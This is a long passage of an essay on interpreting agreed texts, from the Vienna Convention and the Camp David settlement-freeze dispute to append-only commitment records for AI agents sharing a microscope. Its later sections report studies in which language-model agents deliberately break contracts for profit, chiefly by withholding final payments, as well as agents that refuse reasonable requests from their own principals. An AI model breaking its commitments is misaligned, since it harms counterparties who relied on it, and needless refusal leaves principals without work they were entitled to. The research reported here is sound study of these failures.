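Drafts and the circumstances of the signing come second, under Article 32. An interpreter may use them to confirm a meaning, or to find one if the text is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd or unreasonable result. This order makes sense because drafts are full of positions that the negotiators rejected, and a state that joins a treaty years later may never have seen them.

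But the order is less strict in practice. Lawyers usually put the drafts before the judges at the start of a case. As Shabtai Rosenne told the United Nations commission that prepared the Convention, it was "close to a legal fiction" to claim that judges used the drafts only to confirm what they had already concluded. Schwebel noted that the Convention also does not settle what happens when an interpreter consults the drafts for confirmation and they contradict the text's apparent meaning. He thought that good faith required judges to take the contradiction seriously.

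The judges also disagreed about how complete the drafting history was. The majority called it fragmentary because it consisted of two drafts and some amendments, with no account of the discussions. Schwebel called it complete because neither side claimed that anything was missing. The file fully recorded what changed and who asked for it, but not why Qatar agreed. Even one sentence explaining Qatar's reasons would probably have been more useful than the rest of the file.

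### The settlement freeze

Carter and Begin's quarrel over Israeli settlements began with a promise they never put into an agreed record. From 8 pm on 16 September 1978 until after midnight, Carter and Vance met Begin, Dayan and Begin's legal adviser, Aharon Barak, to finish the text on the West Bank and Gaza. The American draft banned new settlements "during the negotiations", as well as the expansion of existing ones.

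*Note Prepared by President Carter* lists the alternatives Begin proposed, including a three-month freeze and a ban on civilian settlements only. Carter rejected them all. He writes that they eventually agreed on exact wording, which Begin would send him in a public letter. Israel would establish no new settlements in the area after the signing and during the negotiations, and the negotiating parties would decide on future ones. Barak's record, which Stein (2023) published in translation, contains nearly the same wording as a proposal from Carter. But in this version Begin replies, "I will think it over and let you know by tomorrow."

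Carter told Sadat the next morning that Israel had agreed. That afternoon Barak brought a letter in which Begin promised a freeze only during the negotiations for "the peace treaty". Begin meant the treaty with Egypt, which the leaders had allowed three months to negotiate. Carter told Barak that the letter was unsatisfactory and sent it back with his own wording. The three leaders signed the accords that evening anyway, and the next day Carter announced the freeze to Congress, as Time's *The Frailties of Diplomacy* recounts.

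| | Carter | Begin |
|---|---|---|
| Begin's answer on 16 September | He agreed to the wording | He asked for time to think |
| "The negotiations" | Talks on self-government in the West Bank and Gaza | Talks on the treaty with Egypt |
| Length of the freeze | Until those talks succeeded | Three months |

Many later accounts say the Americans claimed a five-year moratorium. In his introduction to Barak's record, Stein writes that Carter announced a five-year promise in the days after the summit. Records from that month contradict Stein. In a message to Begin, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*, Carter wrote, "I did not interpret your agreement to imply a five-year moratorium." He repeated this by telephone, according to the State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation*. According to Dinitz's note, Begin complained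 to Carter that an American spokesman had mentioned five years, and Carter denied that Israel had given any such undertaking. The period of self-government that would follow the negotiations was to last five years, and people seem to have confused the two.

Barak's notes are the best evidence of what Begin answered, since he took them in the room. But he stopped writing for part of the meeting, edited the notes afterwards from memory, and marked one of Begin's remarks as uncertain. Carter signed his own note only on 20 September, when the quarrel was already public. Barak's version of the proposed wording also includes the words "unless otherwise agreed", which are missing from Carter's.

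In a draft letter to Carter, Begin claimed that throughout the summit he had accepted proposals with a few set phrases, such as "agreed" or "all right", and that "I shall think about it" was not one of them. Lewis, the American ambassador, reported the draft in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* of 27 September. Lewis answered that Carter's notes contained no such remark.

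Lewis had considered three explanations the day before, in another *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*. Begin might be right about the meeting, he might have been too exhausted to understand what he was accepting, or he might have understood and accepted it, then retreated when his own party attacked him. Dayan's account was more innocent. He said that people had whispered and held separate conversations during the meeting, and that Carter had honestly misunderstood. Quandt, who had been on Carter's staff, concluded that what happened in the room "will never be known".

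If Carter had written out the two sentences that night and asked Begin to initial them, he would have learned at once whether Begin agreed, but not necessarily what Begin meant by "the negotiations". According to Barak's notes, Vance asked about that term during the meeting, and Barak explained that there were two sets of talks. Carter's wording still didn't specify which. Carter later argued that the meaning was obvious because the paragraph came from the section on the West Bank and Gaza, but he had agreed to take it out of that section and put it in a letter. The Bahraini formula lost its reference to a joint request in much the same way. A sentence gets part of its meaning from the text around it, so a drafter who moves it has to state that part explicitly.

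The mistake also hurt Sadat. Lewis told Begin that Sadat had signed the accords believing Israel had accepted the American wording. Begin would not agree to a freeze longer than three months, because he thought the American wording gave the Arabs a veto over Jewish settlement. In October his government decided to expand existing settlements, and Carter was furious. The Israel State Archives' *Buyer's remorse* describes the decision as made "despite the settlement freeze". The American draft had banned expansion, but neither the wording Carter considered agreed nor the letter Begin sent included that ban, so Israel had not broken either man's version of the promise.

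### Correcting an adopted text

Article 79 of the Vienna Convention covers cases where the parties agree on what they meant but discover, after fixing the final text, that it contains an error. If all the signatories agree that there is an error, they can correct the text and have their representatives initial the change, exchange documents setting out the correction, or sign a corrected version of the whole treaty. Many treaties have a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the original. The depositary notifies the signatories of the error and the proposed correction and sets a time limit for objections. If nobody objects, it makes the correction and circulates a formal record of it. The corrected text then replaces the faulty one from the beginning, unless the signatories decide otherwise.

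The procedure also applies when versions in different languages don't match and the signatories agree to correct them. If they don't agree, Article 33 governs. Each official version has equal authority unless the treaty gives one priority, and an interpreter presumes that they all mean the same thing. If Articles 31 and 32 don't resolve a difference, the interpreter chooses the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's purpose. The Court avoids this problem in its own judgments by naming one version as authoritative. It named the English version in 1994 and the French version in 1995. Article 33 could not settle the meaning of *al-tarafan*, because the ministers had signed the Doha Minutes only in Arabic.

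Under Article 79, one signatory can't correct the text alone, however obvious it thinks the error is. If the minutes of the microscope meeting named South instead of East as the group that must consent to loans, all four groups would have to agree that this was a mistake. If South denied it, the others could not use the procedure and would have to argue about what the minutes meant. A party that gains from a mistake can therefore delay its correction. Even before a text is final, correcting a mistake may depend on that party's goodwill. In October 1978 the Americans proposed a map for Israel's first withdrawal from Sinai that put an Israeli settlement on the wrong side of the line, and Carter had to ask Sadat himself to agree to move the line.

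## What should a record shared by agents contain, and how should it change?

Signed minutes record what the parties agreed on one day, but the four groups will own the microscope for years. Their agents will have to look up the terms, act on them and sometimes change them, so they need a record outside the conversation that every agent can read and no agent can alter alone.

### One entry in full

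This is how T4, the term on lending, might look in such a record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term and version | T4, version 1 |
| Exact wording | "Nobody lends the microscope to outsiders unless East consents." |
| Who owes it | North, South, West |
| To whom | East |
| Condition | East has not consented to the loan |
| Status | In force |
| Source | Message 112 |
| Accepted by | East (112), North (113), South (114), West (115) |

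North's agent can see from the creditor's name that it should ask East, not South. The list of acceptances distinguishes T4 from South's proposal on repair costs, which only three groups accepted. Anyone who doubts the entry can use the source to check the original message.

The groups agreed to a sentence, but ordinary software can't reliably work out from it who may release whom, so the record also needs separate fields. A language model usually fills in these fields, and it can get them wrong. The groups should therefore accept the sentence and the fields together.

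Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, use a similar entry for agents that buy, ship and manufacture goods for different companies. Their entry also has fields for the deadline, the remedy if something goes wrong and the evidence that counts as performance. The evidence field would be useful in T3, under which West pays only if the microscope is "delivered" by 1 March. If the crate is on the loading dock on 28 February, North might consider it delivered and West might not.

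A line giving the reason is also worth adding. An agent that knows East's samples stay inside the microscope overnight can better judge a request that nobody foresaw.

### The update procedure

Nobody edits an entry. A change always creates a new version, in six steps.

1. **Propose.** Any group may propose a change. It writes out the full new wording and gives the number of the version that the wording would replace. The old version stays in force.
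2. **Check standing.** Software works out from the current record who has to accept. A release needs every creditor, and a new or heavier duty needs the debtor. An amendment ends one commitment and creates another, so it needs both.
3. **Show the changed wording.** Every group receives the old and new wording side by side, with a list of all the other terms in force and what the proposal would do to each.
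4. **Collect explicit acceptances.** Each acceptance identifies the exact text. Silence does not count, and if anyone changes a word, the collection starts again.
5. **Append.** Once the acceptances are complete, the software adds the new version and marks the old one as replaced, without erasing it.
6. **Reload.** Whenever an agent's software summarises the conversation, it puts the current record back into the agent's context window.

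The condition for step 5 can be exact. Let d be the proposed entry and h(d) its hash, a short code that software computes from the text and that changes if a single character does. Let R be the groups that have to accept, and A(h(d)) the groups whose acceptance contains that code. The software appends d only if

R ⊆ A(h(d)), and the version that d replaces is still the current one.

The second half of the condition matters when two proposals overlap. If South's amendment to T3 takes effect while North's is still waiting for replies, North's draft replaces a version that no longer applies. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that belong to different owners, handles this by attaching hashes of the state before and after each change. The coordinator rejects a change based on an outdated state, and the agent has to redo it on the latest state.

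Other designs also tie acceptance to a particular text. In the bargaining rules of *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), an "accept" message is valid only if it contains a reference to the offer. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) uses the example of an airline that books hotel rooms for stranded passengers. A revised offer is a new record, so any check the airline made of the old offer against its rules doesn't cover the new one.

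Step 2 guards against proposals that leave out someone whose consent is needed. Under the rules of Wang's industrial team, agents may suggest who should confirm a change, but they can't shorten the list that the software derives. The team applies the same principle in step 3, where the software takes the list of other terms from the record. The proposal must mark each obligation as continuing, fulfilled, or ended for another stated reason.

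### What comes from diplomats and what from programmers

Proposals that are not yet binding, the circulation of changed wording, and the use of initials to show acceptance come from diplomacy, where each is part of the single-text procedure or of agreed minutes. The automatic check of standing, the link between an acceptance and a hash, and the append-only log come from computing, as does reloading the record, which diplomats never needed.

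The two traditions conflict in places. A treaty's depositary can treat silence as consent to a correction, which is reasonable for foreign ministries with legal departments. But an agent may be silent because nobody has started it that day, so the groups shouldn't borrow the rule. A corrected treaty also normally replaces the faulty text retroactively, whereas the agents' record should keep the faulty version. If North's agent followed a wrong entry in April, the groups will want to see that entry in June.

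### The delivery slips

On 10 February the manufacturer tells North that the microscope will arrive in the third week of March. Under T3, West would then owe nothing. In message 401, North's agent proposes to replace "1 March" with "1 April".

The software lists all four groups as having to accept. West must accept because it would take on the heavier duty of paying after a delivery in March. North, South and East, the creditors of the old version, only stand to gain, but they are included because software can't always determine whether a change is purely to a creditor's advantage.

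South accepts in message 402. West answers in message 403 that 1 April is fine if the microscope is also installed by then, which is a counterproposal rather than an acceptance. North's agent rewrites the term in message 404, and South has to accept again because its first acceptance applied only to the old text. By 20 February all four groups have accepted the new text.

In message 409, West's agent adds that East doesn't mind outside lending. West isn't the creditor of T4, so the agent's statement is a report about East, and the software sends East a question.

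| Field | T3 before | T3 after | T4 before | T4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wording | West pays its 10 per cent only if the microscope is delivered by 1 March | West pays its 10 per cent only if the microscope is delivered and installed by 1 April | Nobody lends the microscope to outsiders unless East consents | Unchanged |
| Who owes whom | West owes North, South and East | Unchanged | North, South and West owe East | Unchanged |
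| Condition | Delivery by 1 March | Delivery and installation by 1 April | East has not consented | Unchanged |
| Status | Conditional | Conditional | In force | In force |
| Source | Message 60 | Message 404 | Message 112 | Message 112 |
| Accepted by | West (60), North (61), South (62), East (63) | North (404), West (405), South (406), East (408) | East (112), North (113), South (114), West (115) | Unchanged |
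| Notes | None | Version 1 replaced on 20 February | None | West reports that East doesn't mind lending (409), unconfirmed |

What happens to T4 depends on East's reply. If East says West misunderstood, the software closes the note. If East says one company may borrow the microscope for a week, the software records the consent, with the company's name and the dates. The wording still doesn't change, because T4 already allows loans with East's consent. If East says the groups can drop the rule, East releases the other three from it, and T4's status changes to "released".

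T1 and T2 stay at version 1. But the list in step 3 makes the agents check T1, the split of the costs, in case somebody has copied West's deadline into it. An uncorrected copy would leave both 1 March and 1 April in the amended record. It is safer to state each condition once and have other entries refer to it.

If West hadn't answered by 1 March, version 1 would have stayed in force until it expired. North could still have asked West for money after that date, but only as a new commitment.

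If the summary above the reloaded record still mentions 1 March, agents may follow the summary instead of the record, as they did in Min and Chen's tests. The summarising prompt should therefore instruct the model to leave out agreed terms and refer to the record.

### Commitment protocols

Much of this procedure comes from research on commitment protocols, which define a message by what it obliges somebody to do. Other protocols usually listed the permitted order of messages instead. Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, objected that agents following a fixed order can't handle surprises, because they aren't told what any step is for.

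Their example is NetBill, a system for selling software and other goods online. Normally the customer asks for a price, the merchant quotes one, the customer accepts, and the merchant sends the goods in encrypted form. The customer then pays and receives a receipt with the decryption key. A merchant who sends the goods unasked, as a free trial, breaks that order without wronging anyone.

In Yolum and Singh's notation, C(x, y, p) means that x owes p to y, and CC(x, y, p, q) means that x will owe q to y once p is true. The free trial then goes as follows.

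| Event | What the merchant owes afterwards |
|---|---|
| The merchant sends the goods | CC(merchant, customer, payment, receipt) |
| The customer pays | C(merchant, customer, receipt) |
| The merchant sends the receipt | Nothing |

If the merchant sends the receipt before the customer pays, the conditional commitment ends. A run of the protocol is complete when no unconditional commitment is left open, which anyone who has the messages can check.

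Under a rule in the same paper, a commitment holds at time t if an earlier event created it and no event between then and t ended it. Software should apply this rule to find the status of T3, replaying the log instead of trusting a label that may be out of date, like the one that seems to have misled models in the office-chat experiment.

Later researchers worked on cases where no central program keeps the log. *Tosca* (2017) generates protocols that support "commitment alignment", meaning that separate agents draw compatible conclusions about what they owe each other.

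Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) note in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that these methods often required experts to translate an agreement into formal logic. Few people would do that for a small agreement, such as one about sharing a microscope. Language models can now write the translation, which has helped to revive part of the field. However, Azorus, a 2025 system that Singh helped to develop, reasons about commitments but still needs people to define them in advance.

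Several designs from 2026 use language models. In *G2CP* (2026), specialised agents coordinate only through graph operations, in a formal language that includes rules for commitments. *GenCoord* (2026) turns proposals from two agents acting in a physical setting into commitments and checks whether the agents keep them. It scores this separately from success at the original task. Liu combines the ledger with the inbox, so a request from another person's agent arrives as an entry on the task list and a reply changes the status of a commitment.

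### Do the checks help?

Wang's industrial team tested parts of such a system by removing one check at a time. In one comparison, agents had to amend an agreement without dropping any existing obligation. In the full system, the software took the list of obligations from the ledger; the reduced version lacked this check. In 50 cases designed to induce omissions, the final ledger was correct in 37 with the check and 16 without it. In 50 ordinary cases, it was correct in 30 with either version.

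In another comparison, though, the full system did worse than a reduced version that ignored obligations whose condition hadn't yet been met, such as a payment due after inspection. The reduced version reached the correct result in 10 of 50 difficult cases, and the full system in only 1. Wang and colleagues can't say whether the full system blocked legitimate steps or the reduced one allowed unsafe shortcuts, because their logs aren't detailed enough.

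All 40 new runs in a follow-up failed, which shows how a check can go wrong. The agents asked for a confirmation that named the buyer for a new freight charge, but most of their drafts named the logistics company as the creditor. The software correctly rejected the mismatch, but the simulation issued each confirmation only once, so the agents couldn't replace it. A system that rejects an acceptance with the wrong name has to let the party send a corrected one.

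### CT-Bench

Wyse and colleagues compared structured terms with ordinary conversation in a game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of 16 squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green. A player who reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over; otherwise the player scores nothing.

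On "mutually dependent" boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other to finish. In the main version of the game, players can't swap chips. They can only promise to pay for a square when the other player reaches it, and they can break that promise.

In some games, the players had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract before moving. In the structured version, a separate model, the judge, turned the conversation into a list of squares with the giver, receiver and colour for each. Both players had to accept the list, and software then made the transfers. In the natural-language version, the conversation was the contract, and the judge reread it at every move to decide whether it covered the square.

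| Contract on mutually dependent boards | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| Structured list | 79% |
| None | 61% |
| Conversation, interpreted by the judge | 46% |

The first row covers all games in which the players could make a structured contract, including those in which they didn't accept one.

Surprisingly, an informal contract did worse than no contract. Informal and structured contracts both covered an average of 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per player, but each player needed two. The players therefore had to make further deals during the game. Under informal contracts they proposed 1.4 further deals per game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 under structured contracts. The contract was a stated reason for 94 per cent of refusals under informal contracts, compared with 74 per cent under structured ones.

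Wyse and colleagues conclude that the informal contract suppressed further trading because the models relied on it too heavily, which fits the figures. A player with a list of three squares can see that the fourth isn't on it, but one who has only a long, friendly conversation to go on may believe that the other side has taken care of everything.

Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation. The judge approved 1,155 moves and was wrong about three, each time confusing a square with a nearby one. This check couldn't reveal moves the judge wrongly refused. But in a version of the game with direct swaps, players made about as many moves under informal contracts as under structured ones, so wrongful refusals were probably rare.

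However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because players with a structured contract also saw the terms restated and had to accept them a second time. The restatement may have helped as much as the list did. This hardly matters for the microscope, since the update procedure includes both the list and the restatement.

The game is also much simpler than an exchange among four groups over 400 messages. It has two players, and in the main experiment both ran on the same model. All six models date from 2025, and most played each board only once. When the team repeated the games five times with GPT-4.1, its finishing rate under informal contracts changed by 10 percentage points, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

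### Cases that nobody foresaw

Wyse and colleagues concede that precise contracts may do worse where the parties can't foresee every outcome. They couldn't test this in their game, because the board never changes.

Suppose an outside laboratory asks to operate the microscope over the internet. The microscope stays where it is, so this may not be "lending", and a lock that checks only for the category "loan" would let the request through. The commitment's full wording doesn't settle the question, but the reason for the commitment helps, because a remote user could disturb East's samples as easily as a visitor could. In doubtful cases, a sensible default is for the agent to ask the creditor rather than assume permission.

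The groups can also write foreseeable exceptions into a term. Wang's team gives the example of a clause that extends a deadline by two days if someone confirms a transport problem. Using the clause adds an event to the log but doesn't create a new version, and the same event can't extend the deadline twice. If T3 had included a clause like this, the groups might not have needed the exchange in February.

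### Wrong entries

A record can also be precise but still wrong. The constraint extractor described earlier missed up to a tenth of the planted instructions, and models that kept their own ledgers recorded releases by people who had no right to grant them. Software checks can block some bad entries, but they don't correct them. When Wang's team had a model draft 300 agreements, automatic checks stopped 94 invalid ones from taking effect. Of these, 85 could have been repaired, so the share of cases with the right outcome stayed at 65 per cent. It rose to 76 per cent when the model had one chance to repair its draft, and to 79 per cent with several rounds of negotiation.

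The parties' own check is weaker than it looks if they all read the same draft first. In Liu's exploratory experiment, the model with limited means of checking adopted a wrong claim 31.6 per cent of the time when it had already committed to an answer, and 54.2 per cent of the time when the claim came first. Differences in prompt length may explain part of the gap, but guarding against the problem takes little effort. Before North's agent circulates its entry for T3, each of the others could write down what it thinks the term is, and the software could show them where the versions differ.

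### The keeper's power

Whoever keeps the record could change it without the others noticing. To prevent this, Liu has each entry include a hash of the one before it, so that altering an old entry changes every later hash. The parties regularly sign each other's latest hash. If North then rewrites T4, its record no longer matches the hash East holds. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a protocol for people and agents who work together, allows the same kind of linked, signed log, but the protocol's simplest form doesn't require it.

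Hashes reveal tampering with old entries, but a keeper can still draft new ones to its own advantage, as Paul Engo did at the law of the sea conference, or delay circulating a proposal it dislikes. Each group should therefore hold a full copy of the record and be able to send proposals directly to the others.

Confidentiality makes it harder to share a record. In Eberhardt and Habiba's case, an airline negotiates with three hotels that may not see each other's terms. Each hotel can read only its own exchange, so the shared record becomes three private ones. Only the airline can combine them, which gives it power the hotels lack. Eberhardt and Habiba built only part of their system and do not claim that a shared record works better than well-kept separate ones. The four microscope groups have an easier task because all of them are parties to every term. They would face the hotels' problem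 only if two of them made a side deal.

### The cost of asking everyone

Requiring explicit acceptance is meant to prevent false agreements, but it is slow and can easily block real ones, and agents are not yet good at it. In another experiment by Wang's team, agents had to form and manage agreements in 477 simulated cases, with at most 20 decisions in each. They submitted a draft every time and tried to put one into force in 294 cases, but succeeded in only 19, mostly because confirmations were missing. A second version of the software, with different rules, got 77 agreements into force, but it reached the right final result in only 54 cases, compared with 53 for the first version. The agents ran on a small Qwen model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

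The groups can reduce the number of acknowledgements by asking for acceptance only when a commitment changes. The four original terms need 16 acceptances, one from each group for each term. Having the other three groups acknowledge each of the 400 messages would take 1,200 acknowledgements. Liu's protocol similarly lets one side record routine information alone but requires the other side's signature to change a commitment. Disagreements go to the people in charge.

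The protocol also sends a proposal to those people if the other side hasn't answered within an agreed time, and the log shows that the proposal went unanswered. The old version stays in force in the meantime, so whoever benefits from it has a reason not to answer. West may fairly stay silent about a proposal for a later deadline, since T3 exists to protect West. But if the record named South by mistake as the group that must consent to loans, South could stay silent too and keep a right that nobody gave it.

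## Do agents honour terms they have correctly in view?

A correct shared record helps only if the agents act on it. In one of the three histories where the microscope ends up in an outside company's laboratory, North's agent had the exact wording of T4, the term on lending, and lent the microscope anyway. To measure how often language models break a term they have correctly in view, researchers need a test in which the agent is very unlikely to lose track of the term and would gain by breaking it.

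### Eleven weeks with the contract in view

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, called ContractSim. A customer and a caterer negotiate in ordinary prose for up to 50 rounds, then have eleven weeks to carry out the contract. The customer pays in the odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers dishes in the even ones. They can't talk or renegotiate during those weeks, and nobody enforces the contract. In the tests by Wyse and colleagues, by contrast, software carried out the structured contracts.

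Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the contracts weren't good for both sides. In 23 per cent, the chance that two willing parties could fulfil the contract was below 95 per cent, because ingredient prices might rise or supplies might spoil. The models rarely added clauses to cover these risks unless the researchers suggested it.

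The researchers then used 180 ready-made contracts to test keeping a contract separately from negotiating one. Each game began with a new agent whose instructions included the full contract and a statement that the agent had negotiated the terms. Its partner was one of three kinds of conventional program. A complier earns as much as it can within the contract. An exploiter pays or delivers nothing from the start. A conditional complier keeps the contract until the other side breaks it, then stops.

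The researchers ran 4,860 games, which corresponds to 27 pairings on 180 contracts. Nine of the pairings match two programs against each other, so the models played in 3,240 games. The table gives the models' results against the conditional complier, which never broke a contract first if it could avoid it. The last column compares each model's earnings with those of a conditional complier in the same role.

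| Role and model | Broke the contract first | Breaches judged deliberate | Earnings against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | +$3 |
| Customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | +$12 |
| Customer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | +$22 |
| Caterer, Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 89% | +$5 |
| Caterer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 28% | −$8 |
| Caterer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 50% | +$6 |

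GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until the caterer had delivered everything, then withheld the last payment. It kept to the contract in 83 per cent of payment weeks, or about five payments in six. The last payment was due in week 11, after the last delivery in week 10, so the caterer could no longer respond by withholding deliveries. A customer that refused to pay from the first week ended with $200, compared with $344 for one that complied.

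Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether each breach was deliberate by reading the agent's reasoning and its record of payments or deliveries. Averaged over the three models, 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches were deliberate. The judge could not classify 64 of the 291 breaches, nearly all of them by GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no usable reasoning to read. If none of the 64 were deliberate, the share would still be 74 per cent.

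Caterers' breaches had more innocent explanations. Most of Gemini's were planning failures, in which it meant to deliver but had run out of ingredients or cash. GPT-5.6 Sol misread the contract in 18 per cent of its classified breaches as caterer, so having the right text in view doesn't guarantee that an agent understands it. Claude Opus 5 mostly breached knowingly. In one game it delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, and then stopped.

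Difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. In the games with uncertain supplies, models broke contracts about as often with a 95 per cent chance of being able to fulfil them as with a 55 per cent chance. Advising the models to plan ahead made no significant difference either.

### Did the instructions cause the breaches?

The researchers told each customer that its priority was "maximizing your private utility", meaning its remaining money plus the value of the dishes it received. They also told it that a payment could be $0, and they didn't mention any court, penalty or future dealings. A person who thought this was a board game might withhold the last payment too.

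Sajja and colleagues added one sentence telling the agents either to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally or that a breach might lose them future contracts with the same partner. Breaches fell sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent of games. In both cases, customers' earnings fell towards the baseline and caterers' fell well below it. Much of the models' advantage had therefore come from breaking contracts, and caterers that tried to comply did so less efficiently than the program.

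This is good evidence that the models can keep a contract and that the wording of their task strongly affects whether they do. Obedience alone doesn't explain the breaches, because nobody told the agents to break a contract. Customer agents with the same instructions broke between 27 and 90 per cent of contracts, depending on the model, so the models differ in how they prioritise an explicit goal over an obligation the prompt doesn't state.

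The setting also affected how often Claude Opus 5 broke the contract. The researchers rewrote the catering contract as one for hotel cleaning and one for AI computing services, changing the names and multiplying the sums of money but leaving the choices the same. Across both roles and all three partners, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32 per cent of eligible catering games, 44 per cent of cleaning games and 57 per cent of computing games. An agent that only calculated its profit would have behaved the same way in all three settings.

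Every version of the test gave the agent the goal of maximising profit or utility. None used an ordinary instruction, such as "handle this contract for me", so we can't use the breach rates to estimate how models behave by default. The result still matters, because one-sided instructions to maximise are common enough in business.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found frequent promise-breaking in a much simpler setting. Nine models played one-round games in which every player announces a move and then privately chooses one. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke. Some departures also helped everyone. In one game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go, so a player who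 announces a visit and then stays at home may help the others.

More troubling, the reasoning of most of the nine models usually didn't mention that the chosen move broke the announcement. The models may still have noticed, since reasoning can leave out things that influenced a choice. But the omission suggests a case between forgetting T4 and defying it, in which an agent has the term in its context window but gives it no weight. A rule against deliberate breach might not apply to such an agent.

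### When is keeping a contract worth it?

The prospect of future contracts deterred breaches in ContractSim, and Sajja and colleagues work out when it should. Let R be what a party earns from a contract that both sides keep, T what it earns by breaking the contract while the other side complies, and P what it earns when neither side complies. Let δ be the value it places on the next contract relative to the present one, between 0 and 1. If a breach ends cooperation for good, keeping every contract is worth R/(1 − δ), and breaking this one is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping it pays if

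δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

The customer's results give a rough example. Complying earned the customer $344, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $366, and a customer without a working contract has $200, so the threshold is (366 − 344) ÷ (366 − 200), or about 0.13. A customer that expects to deal with the same caterer again should pay the last instalment even if it cares about the next contract only 13 per cent as much as this one. The formula assumes that the dealings have no known end and that the other side always detects a breach.

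Sajja and colleagues also offer an argument that applies to a single contract. It assumes that an agent can choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice, and that the other side can foresee that plan. Nobody would sign with an agent that planned to cheat them badly, so the agent does better by planning to comply and then doing so.

The argument is weakest against partial cheating, the breach that the models committed most. A caterer that expects to lose only the last payment may still prefer the contract to having no customer, in which case the customer loses nothing by planning to withhold that payment. Sajja and colleagues concede that preventing such cheating may require outside incentives.

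Reputation can supply those incentives only if agents act on what they learn about each other. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, using a system called TASMAN. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, each with five issues to settle. A deal needed votes from four of the five agents, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents scored how far they trusted one another and carried only those scores into the next.

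In the main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in at least 82 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. Yet the scores alone didn't significantly raise the number of agreements. A typical failure began with an honest proposal that every honest agent could have accepted. The saboteur rejected it, and so did one honest agent, hoping for better terms. That agent usually knew who the saboteur was but hardly ever noticed that its vote now decided the outcome.

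Explicit advice on using the scores helped one of the two models studied closely. With Grok 4.1 Fast, agreement rose by 9 to 23 percentage points compared with agents that had no scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately but gained much less. Sarker and colleagues then reused the scores that Grok had formed without the advice, to check that the advice hadn't simply produced better scores. Agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points in the setting with only one tough honest bargainer. The advice didn't reliably help when everyone had the same neutral score.

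Both models are fairly old, and two other models already reached agreement in about 95 per cent of games without any scores. TASMAN stops once the parties agree, so its trust scores measure who obstructs a deal and can't show who would later break one. A customer that later withholds the last payment might look like an excellent partner throughout the negotiation.

### Whose side is the agent on?

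Suppose the microscope arrives on 20 February, so West owes its 10 per cent, but West's director tells West's agent to hold on to the money. Lawyers call West the principal, the party for whom the agent acts, and an agent owes its principal loyalty.

Researchers who test the loyalty of AI agents mostly study how well the agents protect a principal from the other side. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines loyalty as keeping the principal's private information from people who could exploit it and resisting their manipulation. In one of its rental negotiations, GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) give the example of an agent selling a car for someone who will accept no less than $12,000. The agent tells the buyer this figure, then gives in to an offer of $11,500. Li works at Pine AI, a company that sells agents that handle billing disputes and similar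 tasks.

Li and Shi also count excessive caution as disloyal. Of the 13 models they tested, three failed more than half the time, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their own principal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents on five duties from the law of agency: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. None of these tests checks whether an agent keeps its word to the other side, so an agent could withhold the last payment on every contract without clearly failing any of them.

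There is a serious case for the agent putting loyalty to West first. The money is West's, and the other groups would pursue West, not its agent, for the debt. The director may also know something the agent doesn't, for instance that North owes West a larger sum. Few people would give an agent access to a bank account if it might pay bills against their orders.

On the other side, West itself made the promise, through its agent, and received a share in the microscope in return, so an agent that pays is carrying out its principal's own decision. The other groups agreed to the purchase because they relied on West's money. If agents dropped such promises whenever it was advantageous, the next group that wanted to buy equipment jointly would have trouble finding partners, and that would hurt West too.

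*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except when an action would break the law. This exception doesn't settle whether a loyal agent should pay its principal's debts, because failing to pay is usually not a crime. Nonpayment gives the creditor a claim, which many businesses treat as a cost.

Asking who decided on the breach resolves much of the conflict. West's director can choose to default and take the consequences. An agent told only to get the best result hasn't been told to default, and defaulting exposes West to claims and lost partners. That decision can reasonably be treated as beyond the agent's authority, so the agent should pay or ask before defaulting. The ContractSim customers did neither, though the test gave them nobody to ask. If the director orders a default, the agent can leave the bill unpaid, but it shouldn't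 tell the other groups that the money is on its way.

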